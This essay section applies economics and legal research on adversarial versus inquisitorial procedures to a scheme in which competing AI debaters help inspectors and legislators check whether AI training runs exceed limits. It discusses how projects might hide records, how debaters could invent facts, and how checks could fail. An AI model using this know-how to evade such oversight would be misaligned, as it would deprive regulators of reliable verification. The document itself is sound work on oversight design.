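Courts and governments relied on opposing advocates long before AI, and economists have studied when this works. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers parties that can hide information but not forge it. A well-informed and skeptical decision-maker may not need competing parties, because such a person assumes that anything missing is bad news, which gives a party with good news a reason to show it. When the decision-maker is less informed or less shrewd,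 competition is generally not enough by itself, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

This gives the panel a reason to treat a missing record as a bad sign and to choose a challenger that gains nothing if the project wins. The theory does not cover debaters that can invent facts, which is another reason to make them attach records.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two advocates may investigate more thoroughly than one neutral person. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarizes the argument. It is hard to check how thoroughly an investigator has searched, and easier to base the reward on the decision that follows. Suppose the panel pays an investigator only if the findings change its decision, and the investigator finds a suspicious power reading. Further searching might turn up an innocent explanation, which would cancel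 the first finding and the reward, so the investigator stops. If the panel hires one person to look for violations and another to look for innocent explanations, each has a reason to keep searching.

Training and instructions can give AI systems incentives similar to those that pay gives people. The panel could tell one AI to search for violations and another to search for explanations, instead of asking a single AI for a balanced report.

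Beniers and colleagues add that it can be better for advocates to take turns searching. If both search at the same time and one finds something early, the other may lose the incentive to continue. In most European countries, for example, spending ministries first argue for larger budgets and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. The panel's timetable follows the same order, with the project giving its briefing before the challenger replies, but taking turns is slower.

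Theorists disagree about whether opposing parties do better than a neutral investigator. Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* presents a model in which the parties do better, even when the investigator is on average as well informed as they are. Kobayashi and Froeb's *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (2000) finds that neither method is always better, because the parties know more but the investigator is neutral.

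Demougin and Deffains warn in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* that what each side can spend on investigation depends mainly on its wealth. That could be a serious problem in an inspection, where the project may have far more computing power than the challenger.

### Experiments with referees, juries and experts

Experiments suggest that the challenger needs at least a hint of what the project is hiding. *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2010; first published in 2000) describes an experiment in which two people argued over a prize that only one of them deserved. In the adversarial version, they presented the facts to a silent referee, who then decided. In the inquisitorial version, the referee questioned them. Referees were more accurate in the inquisitorial version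 when only the undeserving person knew the damaging fact, but more accurate in the adversarial version when the deserving person had a clue about it.

An inspection panel can use both methods. It could question the project itself about matters the challenger knows nothing about, and hold debates where the challenger has searched the records. It should also watch for a tendency to compromise. The silent referees were more inclined to split the prize equally when the decisive fact stayed hidden, but splitting the difference makes little sense when the question is whether a run exceeded a limit.

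Opposing experts have had mixed effects in mock trials. In one, jurors who heard a second expert challenge the first became more skeptical of both, whether or not the first expert's research was sound. In another, with 155 participants, an opposing expert helped jurors understand the limits of a hair comparison, while instructions from the judge made no difference. A debate between AIs could likewise make inspectors more suspicious without making them more accurate. To test for this, the panel could include a few claims already known to be true and count how many get flagged.

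Courts can also appoint their own experts, who resemble the panel's advisor. For the Federal Judicial Center's *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), Cecil and Willging surveyed and interviewed American federal judges. More than half of those who answered the question had talked to their expert without the parties present, though many discussed only practical matters. In one long trial, the judge and the expert discussed the evidence during breaks, and neither told the parties what they had said. Private discussions like these are risky because a court's own expert tends to have a strong influence on the outcome, and the parties cannot correct mistakes they don't hear about. Other judges kept a record of their conversations with the expert and showed it to both sides.

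The panel could do the same with its advisor's notes. Showing them to the project during the briefing would help the project adapt its answers, but the panel could later release the notes on any claim it was inclined to reject, leaving the project time to respond before the vote. Some judges also asked their expert for a preliminary report and let the expert revise it after reading the parties' reports. If the advisor gave its opinion before and after the debate, the panel could see which arguments had changed the advisor's assessment.

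### What changes for a parliamentary committee?

A committee may have two hours where the panel has two days, and its members' attention is scarce. *Competing for Attention*, an economics paper on lobbying, quotes an interest group representative who said that a political contribution mostly buys a chance to talk. The committee could save time by having its staff secure the records, run the advisor and hold most of the debates beforehand. Members would then hear only the three or four claims the staff could not agree on.

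If the government wants to raise the limit on training runs, the staff could also hold debates about the facts, such as whether inspectors could still detect violations, and leave the value questions to the members. AI systems could present arguments on the value questions too, but each model should then argue both sides, because *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models argue better for positions they already hold. The calculation with 100 claims does not apply to value questions.

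Party loyalty weakens the protection that voting gives. Members of one party may make the same mistakes, or vote together whatever they privately believe. A committee of six government and five opposition members could then amount to two independent votes instead of eleven. Weighting votes by confidence would make things worse, since a loyal member could claim to be certain.

The closest evidence is fairly encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debates made both mainstream and skeptical judges more accurate about COVID-19. But those judges answered privately and had no party leaders to please, and no published experiment seems to have tested AI debate on legislators. A committee could recreate some of that privacy by collecting members' first judgments in secret and publishing only the totals.

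Party rivalry can also help. Opposition members have a strong reason to look for what a government would prefer to hide, much like the advocates Dewatripont and Tirole describe. They could choose the challenger and add their own questions. Without that right, a chair from the governing party could keep awkward claims off the agenda, and even a fair debate about the rest would not reveal them.

In a public hearing, officials cannot discuss secret records, and committee members may ask questions to impress voters. But the public may be more willing to accept a decision after hearing both sides. *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (Crombag, 2003) reviews experiments in which people preferred adversarial procedures whichever kind their own country used, though this does not mean that such procedures are more accurate. A committee could read the records and write down its members' judgments in private,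 then hold a public session where the two AI systems argue from whatever the committee can safely disclose.
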